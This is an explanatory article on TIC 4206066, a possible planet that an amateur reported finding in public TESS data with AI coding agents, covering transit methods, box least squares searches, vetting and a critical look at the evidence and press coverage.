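# TIC 4206066: a possible planet found in NASA data with Claude Code and Codex

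## How a planet shows up in starlight, and what "candidate" means

TIC 4206066 is a star about 116 light-years away and a little smaller than the Sun. Its light dips slightly every 3.18 days. As Wright reported in *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?* (2026), Pavel Rabtsevich, a product manager in Spain with no formal training in astronomy, found the dip in public NASA data with the help of AI coding agents. He announced in October 2026 that a planet might be causing it, but nobody has confirmed that the planet exists.

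The data come from the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS), a space telescope launched by NASA in April 2018 and led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An exoplanet is a planet that orbits a star other than the Sun. The star's name, TIC 4206066, comes from its number in the TESS Input Catalog (TIC). According to MIT, every object in the catalog has a unique and permanent number.

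### Transits

Most exoplanets are too faint and too close to their stars for any telescope to photograph, but astronomers can find some of them from the star's light. If a planet's orbit is nearly edge-on as seen from Earth, the planet passes in front of its star once per orbit and blocks a little of the light, usually for a few hours. This passage, called a transit, appears as a shallow dip in the star's light curve, a plot of its brightness over time. The dip repeats at a fixed interval, which is the planet's orbital period.

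The transit depth is the fraction of the star's light that goes missing. Planet and star both present a disc to the observer, and the area of a disc grows with the square of its radius. Hence the formula in *Worlds Beyond* (2008), a strategy for exoplanet research:

transit depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

A distant observer watching the Earth cross the Sun would see the Sun dim by 84 parts per million (ppm). The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) sets the Earth's equatorial radius at 6,378 km and the Sun's radius at 695,700 km. The ratio of the two is 0.00917, and its square, 0.000084, is the fraction of light blocked. The dimming would last at most 12.6 hours, according to *How to Characterize Habitable Worlds and Signs of Life* (2019). Jupiter would block about 1% of the Sun's light, more than a hundred times as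 much as the Earth.

The depth of a dip gives only the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's, so the same dip implies a larger planet around a larger star. In *A Cool Earth-sized Planet Candidate Transiting a Tenth Magnitude K-dwarf From K2* (2026), a dip of 225 ppm implies a planet of about one Earth radius, because the star is only about 70% of the Sun's size. Tripp (2026), in *A Sub-Earth-Sized TESS Planet Candidate*, reports a deeper dip of 365 ppm but infers a smaller planet of 0.70 Earth radii. Its star is a red dwarf, roughly a third as wide as the Sun by the same formula. Rabtsevich puts the possible planet of TIC 4206066 at a little over 1.4 Earth radii. A planet 1.4 times as wide as the Earth would block about 165 ppm of the light from a star the size of the Sun, and somewhat more from a smaller star.

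An error in the star's radius therefore carries over directly to the planet's radius. *The TESS Objects of Interest Catalog from the TESS Prime Mission* (Guerrero, Seager and colleagues, 2021) describes candidates that were ruled out because better measurements showed that the star was larger than previously thought, which meant the transiting object was far too large to be a planet.

Few planets transit. For a small planet on a circular orbit, the chance that a randomly placed observer sees transits is the star's radius divided by the orbit's radius, as *Transits and Occultations* (2010) derives. At the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, the chance is about 0.5%, so even if every such star had a planet at that distance, a search would need about 200 stars to expect one transiting planet. The chance is higher for closer orbits. A planet with a period of 3.18 days around a star of the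 Sun's mass has an orbit about 4% as wide as the Earth's, and its chance of transiting is roughly one in ten. Planets with short periods also have more transits in the same stretch of data, which is why transit surveys find so many planets that orbit in a few days.

### How TESS observes

TESS has four cameras, which together cover a strip of sky 24 degrees wide and 96 degrees long, called a sector. It observes one sector for about 27 days, the time it takes to orbit the Earth twice, and then turns to the next. A planet with a 3.18-day period would transit about eight times while TESS observed one sector, but any transits that fall into gaps in the data would be missed.

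TESS covered about 70% of the sky in 26 sectors during its first two years, and it has since observed much of that area again. The average target has about three sectors of data in the archive, according to NASA's *TESS General Investigator* (2025), a guide for astronomers proposing observations. TESS was due to observe TIC 4206066 again in Sector 110, which NASA scheduled for October 31 to November 26, 2026.

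Observations from sectors years apart measure the period far more precisely than a single sector can. Anyone can calculate when past and future transits should occur from an ephemeris, which consists of a period and one reference time, but small errors in the period accumulate with every orbit. If the true period differs from 3.18 days by one minute, a prediction two years ahead will be almost four hours off. Later sectors also provide more chances to identify a spurious signal, because its dips may not recur at the predicted times.

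TESS records the sky in two ways. Full-frame images cover every star in the field. TESS took one every 30 minutes in its first two years and now takes one every 200 seconds. For selected stars, it also sends down small cut-outs, or "postage stamps", typically 11 pixels on a side, every 120 or 20 seconds. Each sector has room for about 10,000 selected stars proposed by outside researchers, in addition to those the mission picks. A two-hour transit spans 4 of the old half-hour images, 36 of the current full-frame images or 60 of the two-minute measurements. TESS makes all of these by adding up the same two-second exposures, so a faster cadence collects no extra light, but it shows the timing and shape of the dip in more detail.

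NASA's software also turns the chosen stars' postage stamps into light curves and searches the two-minute ones for transits. The full-frame images contain many more stars but take more work to use. In the first two years, MIT's software made about half a million light curves per sector from these images.

The weak point of TESS's design is its large pixels. Each covers a square of sky 21 arcseconds wide (the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds across), while the pixels of Kepler, NASA's earlier planet-hunting telescope, were about 4 arcseconds wide. One TESS pixel can hold several stars, and a light curve adds up the light from several pixels, about 11 for a tenth-magnitude star, so light from neighbouring stars gets included. If a star a hundred times fainter than the target sits in the same pixel and loses 2% of its own light to an eclipse, the total falls by about 200 ppm, much as if a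 small planet had crossed the target. When two stars share a pixel, Guerrero and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to tell from TESS data alone which one is dimming. Ground-based telescopes take sharper images, which can often show which star it is.

### From signal to confirmed planet

Software does the first search by cutting a light curve into segments one trial period long, overlaying them and checking for a dip that lines up. It repeats this for many other periods. NASA's software records a "threshold-crossing event" when the combined dip exceeds 7.1 times the noise, the data contain at least two transits, and the signal passes further statistical checks.

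Most of these events have causes other than planets, including variable stars, pairs of stars that eclipse each other, and, in many cases, the spacecraft itself. Guerrero and colleagues report that NASA's software produced 1,458 events in Sector 12, and that automatic checks cut them to 360 for people to look at. A team of at least three people then vets each remaining signal by eye, using the star's known properties and the results of the automatic tests.

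A signal that survives is called a planet candidate. *The TESS Triple-9 Catalog* (2022), a uniform vetting of 999 TESS signals, uses the term only for signals that pass all of its tests. It classes the rest as false positives, meaning dimmings caused by something other than a planet of that star. NASA uses "candidate" for a signal that is likely to be a planet but needs follow-up observations from other telescopes. Under both definitions, a candidate may still turn out not to be a planet. How strong a candidate is depends on which tests the signal has passed and who ran them. Even the mission's own vetting lets through many false positives. By the time Guerrero and colleagues wrote their paper, follow-up had shown that 565 of their 2,241 candidates were false positives.

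A candidate becomes a validated planet when a statistical calculation puts its chance of being a false positive below an agreed threshold, commonly about 1%. The calculation compares a planet with other explanations, given the shape of the dip, the known nearby stars and how common each arrangement is. Tripp's candidate doesn't meet that threshold. Its signal recurs across eight sectors, but its star has a companion 0.85 of a TESS pixel away, and the false-positive probability is 0.26. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the planet is real but orbits the companion.

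The stricter way to confirm a planet is to measure its mass. An orbiting body pulls its star back and forth, and this motion shifts the lines in the star's spectrum. If the star's velocity swings by tens of kilometres per second, the companion is too massive to be a planet. A planet the size of the Earth changes its star's velocity by a few metres per second at most, which only the most precise instruments can detect, and only on fairly bright stars. Mass and radius together also give the planet's density.

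Catalogues use the word "confirmed" more broadly. The TESS catalogue lists validated planets without a measured mass under the same heading as planets with one. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Exoplanet Criteria for Inclusion in the Archive* require an object of no more than 30 Jupiter masses that is not drifting free of any star, enough follow-up to make a false positive unlikely, and a peer-reviewed paper. The archive removes a planet's confirmed status if later peer-reviewed work traces its signal to something else, as Christiansen, McElroy and colleagues (2025) explain in *The NASA Exoplanet Archive and Exoplanet Follow-up Observing Program*. This happened to a planet once announced around Alpha Centauri B, in the star system nearest to the Sun.

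### Who hands out the labels

A TESS Object of Interest, or TOI, is a signal that the TESS Science Office at MIT has vetted and judged worth following up. The office numbers each TOI, with an integer for the star and a decimal for the object around it. MIT's *TOI Releases* warns that the list is based on preliminary data and is likely to contain false positives.

MIT's *What are TOI Releases?* invites anyone who finds a candidate to submit it to ExoFOP, a public website where astronomers share follow-up observations. A submission with the required minimum of parameters becomes a community TOI, or CTOI, numbered after the star's TIC entry. The mission's team then reviews it and may promote it to a full TOI, which means the team's vetters found the signal promising. By 2025 the community had filed more than 3,400 CTOIs, and the TESS project had promoted 20% of them, according to Christiansen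 and colleagues.

The mission does not aim for a complete census, so outsiders can find candidates it misses. In the first two years, its vetters skipped full-frame signals from stars fainter than magnitude 10.5, and its automatic checks sometimes threw out good candidates. Of the 169 CTOIs from those years that had become TOIs by October 2020, 106 were signals that the mission's software had detected but its triage had wrongly discarded.

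A person can also announce a candidate that has neither label, as Tripp did. The signal from TIC 4206066 is a candidate in the loose sense because, according to Wright, Rabtsevich chose and ran the tests behind it with AI tools.

### Coding agents and public data

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that follows a person's instructions to write programs, run them, read the results or error messages and revise its work. Coding agents are well suited to planet searches because the data are free and a program can download them. NASA puts all TESS data in a public archive once processing and validation are complete, with no period of exclusive use. Programs can query the NASA Exoplanet Archive, for example through the Python package Astroquery, and the archive supplies scripts for bulk downloads. Much of the professional software is also open, including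 the code that sorts threshold-crossing events for MIT's vetters, so an agent can assemble a search largely from existing parts. *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra* (Faisal, 2026) describes a search of Kepler data for which Codex compared published methods of finding transits and combined them into one program. Kevin Hardegree-Ullman of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute told Wright that people will probably keep using AI tools to combine public code for searches and basic vetting. Hardegree-Ullman was less hopeful about using them to confirm planets, because astronomers must compete for time on a limited number of telescopes and some stars are too faint to measure.

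## What Rabtsevich says he and the AI tools did

Almost everything known about how the signal was found comes from Rabtsevich's posts on X and his answers to Wright. He was 28, had no telescope, and subscribed to several AI tools.

He did the search in September 2026. By his account, he began with TESS measurements of more than 126,000 stars from one strip of sky that the telescope watched between November 2025 and early January 2026. He gave the data to Claude Code, Codex and Jev, a new model from TypeSafe AI, and prompted them to look for patterns of dimming that planets could cause. He narrowed the candidates over several rounds and settled on TIC 4206066. He fetched the star's measurements from 2018 and 2020 and found dips at the same interval. After that, he ran 74 tests with Claude Code to try to disprove his hypothesis. He told Wright that the search and the tests took about two weeks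 and that he could not have processed so much data without the tools.

### Who did what

Rabtsevich says he made the decisions himself. "I decided which tests to run, judged whether a result was strong enough," he told Wright, adding that he also chose what to keep. For example, the same star's light also dips every 11.13 days, which could be caused by another planet, but he considers the evidence for that one weaker.

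The methods seem to have come largely from the models. Rabtsevich says he did not accept their first answers and pushed them "round after round, to improve their own methods". So a person without training in astronomy was judging the output of techniques he had mostly not designed. Repeated revision is also risky, because each new version of a method gives noise another chance to look like a planet, and someone who stops revising when a good signal turns up will tend to overrate it. The usual remedy is to test the signal on data that wasn't used to find it, which is why the older measurements matter.

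He also checked the models' answers against other models, though Wright does not report which model checked which. This can catch a bug or an invented number, since a second model is unlikely to make the same mistake. It is less likely to catch errors that the models share. Two models that learned from much the same literature may recommend the same unsuitable method, and if both use the same light curve, any flaws in it, such as light from a neighbouring star, will affect both analyses.

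Only the 74 tests are attributed to a particular tool. Wright names all three systems together for the search, but what is known about Jev narrows down its likely role.

### Jev

TypeSafe AI describes itself as a lab that builds AI to make decisions within software. Its first model, Jev, is in early access. Daws (2026) reported the launch on September 16, 2026, in *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic*, and wrote that the company's founder helped invent ChatGPT. Rabtsevich announced his candidate three weeks later, so he did all his work with Jev in those three weeks unless he had access before the launch.

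Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) explains that a program sends Jev a description of a situation and questions whose answers must take a fixed form. Jev returns a choice or a score, with probabilities and a level of confidence. Unlike Claude Code or Codex, it writes neither text nor programs. TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic.

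Searching for repeating dips is almost entirely arithmetic, so Jev probably did not do it. Sorting the results would suit it better. A program written by one of the coding agents could describe each signal's period, depth and shape, and ask Jev whether it looks more like a planet, a pair of eclipsing stars or noise. This is a guess at how Rabtsevich used it. Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read), so a 1,000-token description for each of the 126,000 stars would cost about $5.30 in total. At the 100 to 500 milliseconds per answer that Botmonster Tech gives, the job would take 3.5 to 17.5 hours, even with one request at a time.

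TypeSafe has published no benchmark scores for Jev, so outsiders have little basis for estimating how often it would sort such signals correctly. This is a limited concern for TIC 4206066, because sorting errors could discard real planets or pass worthless signals but could not create a dip in a star's light curve.

### How a box search works

The standard algorithm for finding transits in large numbers of light curves is box least squares, which Géza Kovács, Shay Zucker and Tsevi Mazeh published in 2002. It treats a transit as a box-shaped dip, with one constant brightness outside the transit and a slightly lower one during it. Real transits have sloping sides, but the difference hardly matters when the dip is shallow and noisy.

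1. Remove slow variations. Starspots and instrumental drift change a star's measured brightness over days, often by more than a small planet would. The program estimates this trend, for instance with a running median about a day wide, and divides the light curve by it. If the window is too narrow, this step erases the transits as well.
2. Fold the light curve. To overlay segments one trial period long, the program replaces the time of each measurement with the remainder after dividing by that period.
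3. Fit a box. For a trial start time and duration, the program averages the measurements inside the box and those outside it. The difference between the two averages is the depth.
4. Score the box. The score is the amount by which the box reduces the sum of squared errors, compared with a flat line through all the data. If all measurements are equally precise, it equals

   score = depth² × (number inside × number outside) / total number

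5. Repeat for other start times, durations and periods, and keep the box with the highest score.

Twelve made-up hourly measurements show how this works. They differ from the star's normal brightness by +20, −10, −190, 0, −20, +10, −210, +20, 0, −20, −200 and 0 ppm. A flat line at their average, −50 ppm, gives a sum of squared errors of 92,000.

Folding at a trial period of four hours puts three measurements in each of four slots. The third slot receives −190, −210 and −200, which average −200, while the other nine measurements average 0. The depth is therefore 200 ppm and the score is 200² × (3 × 9) / 12 = 90,000, so the box accounts for nearly all of the variation. The best one-hour boxes at four trial periods compare like this:

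| Trial period | Measurements in the box | Average inside | Average outside | Depth (ppm) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 3 hours | 4 | −52.5 | −48.75 | 3.75 | 38 |
| 4 hours | 3 | −200 | 0 | 200 | 90,000 |
| 8 hours | 2 | −195 | −21 | 174 | 50,460 |

At three hours, the dips fall into different slots and the signal disappears. Half and double the true period score fairly well because some dips still line up, so a careful search compares the best period with its multiples and fractions before accepting it.

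In real data, the dip is often smaller than the scatter of the individual measurements, and folding makes it detectable. Dividing the square root of the score by that scatter gives the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a planet blocks 200 ppm of a star's light, and single measurements scatter by 400 ppm. No single measurement would reveal the planet, but eight two-hour transits contain 288 measurements at TESS's current full-frame cadence. Together they give a ratio of about 8.4, above the 7.1 that NASA's software requires.

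The trial periods must also be close together. With eight orbits between the first transit and the last, an error of 15 minutes in the period shifts the last dip by two hours, enough to move a two-hour transit entirely outside the box. A program therefore tries thousands of periods for each star, and many start times for each period.

The threshold matters because the search makes so many attempts. If each of 126,000 stars gets the equivalent of 10,000 independent trials, the search makes 1.26 billion in total. Purely random noise would push about 40,000 of them above a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. With a threshold of 7.1, the chance of even one such false alarm is below one in a thousand. Real noise isn't purely random, so some false alarms still get through.

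Neither Wright nor two later reports, Darth Sahara's *Claude Code помог найти возможную экзопланету в архиве NASA* (2026) and PCWPlus' *A Claude Code segítségével felfedezhettek egy új bolygót*, name the algorithm or the threshold Rabtsevich used. Box least squares would have been an easy choice for his agents. MIT uses it on TESS's full-frame images, and Astropy, a free Python library for astronomers, includes a version that takes a few lines of code to run.

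### What others can check

Rabtsevich announced the candidate in a thread on X on October 7, 2026. That same week he used Zenodo, a public repository for research files, to post the times when the star should dim in November. He promised in the thread to report the outcome whether or not the dips arrive on time. Wright, Darth Sahara and PCWPlus don't mention him releasing his code, prompts or agent session logs.

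Anyone can check for a dip every 3.18 days by folding the star's light curve, from public TESS data, at that period. Rabtsevich's predictions are also specific enough to be proven wrong. Testing these claims depends little on whether he remembers the search accurately or which model did what.

Rabtsevich is the only source for the history of the search. Other people could search the same 126,000 stars, but without his code they could not repeat his search. The press reports also don't give the number of signals that he or the models rejected before settling on this one. That number would help in judging the result, because a signal that stood out at once from 126,000 stars is more impressive than the best of several hundred doubtful ones. The count of 74 tests is also hard to interpret, since some of them may be variations on the same check.

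His account of the division of labour is plausible given what coding agents could do in 2026. Still, people often misjudge their own share in joint work, and an interview cannot show how often he overruled a model or followed its lead. Session logs would be much better evidence because they would show the order in which he and the agents tried things, including failed attempts.

### From candidate to discovery in the headlines

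According to PCWPlus, the first post in the thread began "I think I found a planet nobody knew existed". Press coverage did not always keep that hedge. The headline of Wright's October 9 article was a question about whether Claude had helped to discover a planet. On October 11, the French site Journal du Geek published Coirault (2026), *Grâce à Claude Code, cet internaute affirme avoir trouvé «une planète»*. That headline attributed the find to Rabtsevich but replaced "I think" with a claim to have found a planet, although the summary beneath it used the word "candidate".

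Three days later the same site dropped the attribution. *Depuis son bureau avec l'aide de l'IA, ce chercheur indépendant* (Carballeda, 2026) said in its headline that an independent researcher had just discovered a new planet, and in its summary that his method seemed to have proved itself. Nothing had justified the change, since TESS had not yet begun its new observation.

Other outlets were more careful. PCWPlus, a Hungarian technology site, wrote on October 13 that a planet "may" have been discovered and that the discovery was not yet official. On October 16, Darth Sahara, writing for the Russian site iXBT, called it a possible exoplanet and warned that even dips at the predicted times would not be final proof.

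The coverage also simplified who did what. The headlines from Wright, Coirault, PCWPlus and Darth Sahara mention Claude or Claude Code but not Codex or Jev. PCWPlus even suggested that if the new data support the hypothesis, the discovery will be credited to Claude, alongside an enzyme system the model had helped find. Rabtsevich himself credits Claude Code with the 74 tests and part of the search.

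PCWPlus credits its story to the news site Cybernews, and Darth Sahara credits its story to the technology site XDA. The claims they repeat about the search go back to Rabtsevich, so reports in different languages are not independent confirmations.

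## The repeated dip in three sets of TESS data

The evidence in the archive is a dip in brightness that lasts about two hours and repeats every 3.18 days. Rabtsevich first found it in TESS data from late 2025, then in data from 2018 and 2020. According to Darth Sahara, he counts 23 dips across the three sets.

### Sectors and dates

The newest data come from Sector 98, which Wright links to when describing the 126,000 stars. According to NASA's *Sector 98*, TESS watched that strip of the southern sky from November 9, 2025 to January 5, 2026. That is about twice as long as usual. MIT's *Observation Sector 98* lists it as one of two sectors that cover four of the telescope's orbits around the Earth instead of two.

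TESS collected 55.94 days of data in that time and paused seven times, for about five hours each. A dip that repeats every 3.18 days would occur about 18 times, and the pauses would probably hide or cut short no more than one. Sector 98 should therefore contain 17 or 18 dips.

Wright gives only the years of the two older sets. TESS began regular observations on July 25, 2018, according to NASA's *Observing dates*, so the first set dates from the second half of 2018. The other dates from the second half of 2020, because TESS observed the northern sky in the first half of that year. Because the telescope points away from the Sun, it returns to a star at about the same time of year, so the two sets most likely date from the last three months of 2018 and 2020.

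The count of 23 dips is lower than expected from these dates. An ordinary sector holds about eight dips, so one such sector from each older year, plus Sector 98, should give about 33. Rabtsevich may have counted only the clearest dips, or dropped noisy stretches of data. NASA notes, for example, that stray light from the Earth reached one of the four cameras near the start of each orbit in Sector 98. He may also have used only half of that sector, which would leave the equivalent of three ordinary sectors, or about 24 dips. A planet on a steady orbit cannot skip a transit, so ten dips missing from good data would be evidence against a planet. A plot of the star's brightness at all the predicted times, including those without a clear dip, would show whether any are missing.

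The spacing of the dips makes an instrumental cause less likely. TESS orbits the Earth every 13.7 days (Winn 2024, *The Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite*), and stray light tends to follow that cycle. A search might pick up the stray light at 13.7 days or at a simple fraction of that, such as 6.85, 4.57 or 3.43 days, but the dips repeat every 3.18 days, which is not one of these. TESS also fires its thrusters to slow its reaction wheels, and this can disturb the measurements. It did so about once a week in Sector 98 but every few days in 2018, which is closer to the interval between dips, so the 2018 data deserve more suspicion on this point.

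### Signal-to-noise and the search threshold

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the depth of a dip with the random error in measuring it. Averaging several dips leaves the depth unchanged, but the random errors partly cancel, and the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of dips. Hence:

signal-to-noise = (depth / error for one dip) × √(number of dips)

Four times as many dips are needed to double the ratio.

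Wright describes TIC 4206066 as a little smaller than the Sun, so a similar star can be used to estimate the depth of its dip. IPAC, the Caltech astronomy centre that runs the NASA Exoplanet Archive, lists one with 0.868 times the Sun's radius. A planet 1.4 times as wide as the Earth would block about 220 ppm of that star's light. If single measurements again scatter by 400 ppm, the average of the 36 full-frame measurements in a two-hour dip has an error of 400 / √36, or about 67 ppm.

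| Dips combined | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 8 (one ordinary sector) | 9.3 |
| 18 (Sector 98) | 14.0 |
| 23 (the reported count) | 15.8 |
| 33 (the expected count) | 19.0 |

Doubling the noise would halve every figure in the table. The formula also assumes that errors in different measurements are unrelated. If the star's brightness drifts over several hours, neighbouring measurements are too high or too low together, and averaging them reduces the error less.

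These ratios are high enough that earlier searches might have been expected to find the dip. A star slightly smaller than the Sun and 116 light-years away should be about eighth magnitude, which is bright for TESS. Under these assumptions, one ordinary sector of data would be enough to put the dip above the ratio of 7.1 that NASA's software requires, and TESS had observed the star in 2018 and 2020. Either the mission's searches missed a fairly strong signal, or the signal is weaker than the calculation suggests. A miss is quite possible, because the mission's triage wrongly discarded good signals in its first two years. But a weaker signal would make the other evidence less secure, so the dip's measured depth and its error are among the first figures an astronomer would want.

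The full search of 126,000 stars needs a high threshold because it involves roughly 1.26 billion trials. A threshold of 5 would let through about 360 false alarms, and a threshold of 6 about one. The margin up to 7.1 allows for noise that produces more false alarms than the formula predicts.

A search of one star could use a threshold below 7.1. With 10,000 trials, a threshold of 5 would give a false alarm in about three of every thousand searches. The threshold can be lower still for the older data on TIC 4206066, because Rabtsevich already had a period from Sector 98. Even if he let the dips start at any point in the 76-hour cycle, he would have only about 38 separate two-hour slots to try. Random noise would produce a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 4 in one of those slots in about one of every 800 such searches. Dips in the 2018 and 2020 data could therefore add real support without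 reaching 7.1 on their own.

Just passing the threshold does not prove that a signal is real, even in a professional search. The signal that Tripp followed up had a detection statistic of 7.95 in NASA's search, and he puts the chance of a false alarm for that star below 3%, at 95% confidence. A high ratio also does not show what caused the dip. Wanderers, a volunteer project that uses AI agents to check TESS signals, found 23 strong repeating signals among its first 1,998 stars and ruled out every one as a planet. At the same rate, 126,000 stars would yield about 1,450 such signals.

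### The hidden-data predictions

In one of the 74 tests, Rabtsevich gave Claude Code two of the three data sets and asked it to predict when the star would dim in the third. He did this three times, hiding a different set each time, and reports that the predictions were correct in all three cases.

The agent could make such a prediction by fitting an ephemeris to the times of the known dips and correctly counting the orbits between the data sets. If a program can time each dip to within 15 minutes, eight dips in one sector give the period to within about 2.3 minutes. About 230 orbits separate late 2018 from late 2020, and miscounting by one would change the calculated period by 20 minutes, so the right count is easy to recognise.

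The three predictions are not equally difficult. The figures below assume eight dips in each older set and 18 in Sector 98.

| Hidden data | Data used | Typical error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2020 and 2025–26 | 8 minutes |
| 2020 | 2018 and 2025–26 | 4 minutes |
| 2025–26 | 2018 and 2020 | 23 minutes |

The 2020 data are the easiest to predict because they lie between the other two sets. To predict the 2025–26 dips, the agent has to extrapolate five years ahead from a period measured over two years, so any error in the period adds up. Even so, the 23-minute error is small compared with a two-hour dip and a 76-hour cycle.

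A success rules out a glitch in one sector and noise that happened to line up in Sector 98, because neither would leave dips at the right times in the other sectors. A spurious dip at a random point in the cycle would land within an hour of the prediction only 2.6% of the time. A success also shows that the interval between dips has stayed nearly constant for seven years. Starspots are rarely that regular, because they form, drift and fade. The test cannot distinguish a planet from anything else that repeats as regularly, such as a pair of eclipsing stars.

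Three successes, however, are little more evidence than one. An ephemeris has only two adjustable numbers, and two data sets are enough to fix both, so only the third set can test it. If all three sets fit one ephemeris, the test will succeed whichever set the agent leaves out.

By Rabtsevich's account, he set the test after he had found the 2018 and 2020 dips, so he knew that the answers would fit. He would presumably have dropped the star if they had not, and hiding the data from the model does not undo that selection. The model may not have been fully blind either. A period refined on all three data sets would reveal much of the answer if it appeared in the prompt or in a file that the agent could read.

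Rough arithmetic shows how much the choice of star could matter. With 15-minute timings, Sector 98 alone fixes the period to about 40 seconds, which becomes an error of 6.5 hours by the time we count back to 2020. If a search allows twice this error in either direction, a third of the cycle counts as a match, so a spurious dip at a random time in the 2020 data has a one-in-three chance of seeming to fit. The 2020 dips then sharpen the period, leaving only 2.6% of the cycle acceptable in 2018. A spurious signal would therefore pass both checks about once in 110 tries. If Rabtsevich had compared a hundred doubtful signals with the older data, he could expect about one to pass by luck.

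That calculation considers only the timing. The dips must also have about the same depth in every set, and noise would seldom produce this if each older set has a signal-to-noise ratio near 9. If the older dips are much weaker, chance remains a serious possibility. Reporting the signal-to-noise ratio for each set would therefore be more informative than saying that the predictions were correct.

Tripp ran a stronger version of the test. He used an ephemeris from 2019–2023 data to predict when the dip would occur in 2026. The dip appeared at the predicted times with a depth of 304 ± 43 ppm, about seven times its error. He also scrambled the 2026 data so that real dips would no longer line up, and none of the scrambled versions gave a dip as deep. The 2026 data had played no part in NASA's search or in his choice of the star, so selection does not weaken this evidence.

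A forecast is a demanding test only if it is precise. In *TESS transit times and updated ephemerides for HD 1397 b, WASP-161 b*, Stinga (2026) reports that published predictions for HD 1397 b, a known planet, had become uncertain by 1.4 to 5.7 hours by 2025–26, and that observed transits were as much as 6.3 hours from the predicted times. Stinga reduced the uncertainty for 2027 to less than one minute by fitting TESS data from 2018 to 2026. If the dips of TIC 4206066 are real, seven years of them should similarly allow a forecast for November 2026 that is precise to a few minutes.

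### Size, orbit and temperature

Rabtsevich's figures for the planet depend on the star's properties as well as on the dips. IPAC lists two stars similar to the one he describes that have planets with well-measured orbits. The first star has 0.868 times the Sun's radius and a surface temperature of 5,298 kelvin (K), and the second has 0.86 solar radii and a temperature of 5,151 K. Scaling their planets' orbits to a 3.18-day period gives a fair idea of what to expect at TIC 4206066.

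The error in the first star's radius is 3.6%. A signal-to-noise ratio of 15.8 means an error of about 6% in the depth, which adds a 3% error to the planet's radius because the depth depends on the radius squared. Combining the two errors gives a planet radius of 1.4 ± 0.07 Earth radii. Wright describes the planet as "1.4 times bigger than Earth", and Darth Sahara specifies that this refers to the radius. The planet's volume would be about 2.7 times Earth's.

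The size of the orbit follows from Kepler's third law, under which the orbit's radius is proportional to the period to the power of two-thirds. The first star's planet has a period of 3.77 days and orbits at 11.25 times the star's radius. With a period of 3.18 days, it would orbit at 10.0 times the star's radius, which is 0.041 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun), or about 6 million kilometres. The same calculation for the second star gives 0.044 AU.

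The orbit and the star's radius set a limit on how long a transit can last. On a circular orbit, a small planet crossing the middle of the star takes about

longest transit = (period / π) × (star radius / orbit radius)

For the first star, a planet crossing the centre of the disc would take 76.3 hours / π / 10.0, or 2.4 hours, plus a couple of minutes for the planet's own width. A planet crossing nearer the edge takes a shorter path, and the average crossing time over all possible paths is about 79% of the maximum, or 1.9 hours. The reported two hours fits well, and would mean that the planet passes about halfway between the centre and the edge.

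A transit of about two hours would be too long for a typical red dwarf a third as wide as the Sun, where a planet on a circular 3.18-day orbit could transit for at most about 1.3 hours. Tripp's candidate, which orbits a red dwarf every 4.2 days, has transits of 1.28 hours. But "about two hours" is imprecise and would fit a wide range of stars somewhat smaller than the Sun.

The reported temperature is harder to reconcile with the rest. A planet settles at the temperature where it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. It absorbs starlight over the area of its disc and, if winds spread the heat evenly, radiates from its whole surface, which is four times as large. The planet's size cancels out, leaving:

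planet temperature = star temperature × √(star radius / (2 × orbit radius)) × (1 − fraction of light reflected)^¼

Both star and planet temperatures are in kelvin. The results, converted to Fahrenheit, are well above the 1,000 °F that Wright reports:

| | First star | Second star |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit radius | 0.041 AU | 0.044 AU |
| Longest transit | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Temperature if the planet reflects no light | 1,670 °F | 1,520 °F |
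| Temperature if it reflects 30% | 1,490 °F | 1,350 °F |

To be as cool as 1,000 °F, the planet would have to reflect more than 70% of the light it receives. If winds did not spread the heat, the day side would be even hotter, and the disagreement would grow.

The star could be cooler than these two. A typical star of about 4,050 K would heat the planet to 1,000 °F, but its radius would be only about 0.63 times the Sun's, which is hard to describe as a little smaller than the Sun. A planet of 1.4 Earth radii would then cause a dip of about 415 ppm, nearly twice the estimate above. Alternatively, the article's 1,000 °F may be a mislabeled 1,000 K, which is 1,340 °F and close to the table's lowest value. The star's radius and temperature in the TESS Input Catalog would show which explanation is right. The error would not affect the case for a planet, since the planet's temperature follows from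 its orbit and isn't used to detect the dip.

### The 11.13-day pattern

The second pattern, which Rabtsevich considers less convincing, has a suspicious period. At 11.13 days, it is exactly 3.5 times the first pattern's 3.18 days, so two cycles of the second last as long as seven of the first. Planets in the same system sometimes have periods in simple ratios such as 2:1 or 3:2, but 7:2 is uncommon. Allowing for rounding, the ratio of two unrelated periods would fall this close to a multiple of one half about 3% of the time.

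A box search can produce such a pattern from the first signal alone. Suppose the program tries a period of 11.13 days and places its first box on a real dip that repeats every 3.18 days. The next box falls 3.5 orbits later, midway between two dips, when the star is at its normal brightness. The third box falls on a dip again. Only half of the boxes contain a 220 ppm dip, so the program reports an average depth of 110 ppm.

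This false pattern would have half the depth of the original, and there are 3.5 times as many dips as boxes, so its signal-to-noise ratio would be (1/2) × √(1/3.5), or 27%, of the original's. If the 23 dips have a ratio of 15.8, the false pattern would have a ratio of 4.2, which could well look like weak evidence for a second planet.

The simplest test is to compare alternate events. If the second pattern's dips come from the first, every other event will be about 220 ppm deep and the ones between will be absent. A separate planet would block the same amount of light each time, and the dip would be deeper whenever both planets crossed the star together. The three data sets should cover about ten events, or five of each kind. With the noise assumed earlier, the difference between the two averages would have an error of about 42 ppm, so a 220 ppm difference would be easy to detect.

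A second test is to delete the measurements around the 3.18-day dips and run the search again. The 11.13-day pattern will disappear if it consists of reused 3.18-day dips, but if a separate planet causes it, at least half of its transits will remain at full depth. Searches for additional planets normally begin by removing the first signal this way, but neither Wright nor Darth Sahara reports whether Rabtsevich did so before the 11.13-day pattern appeared.

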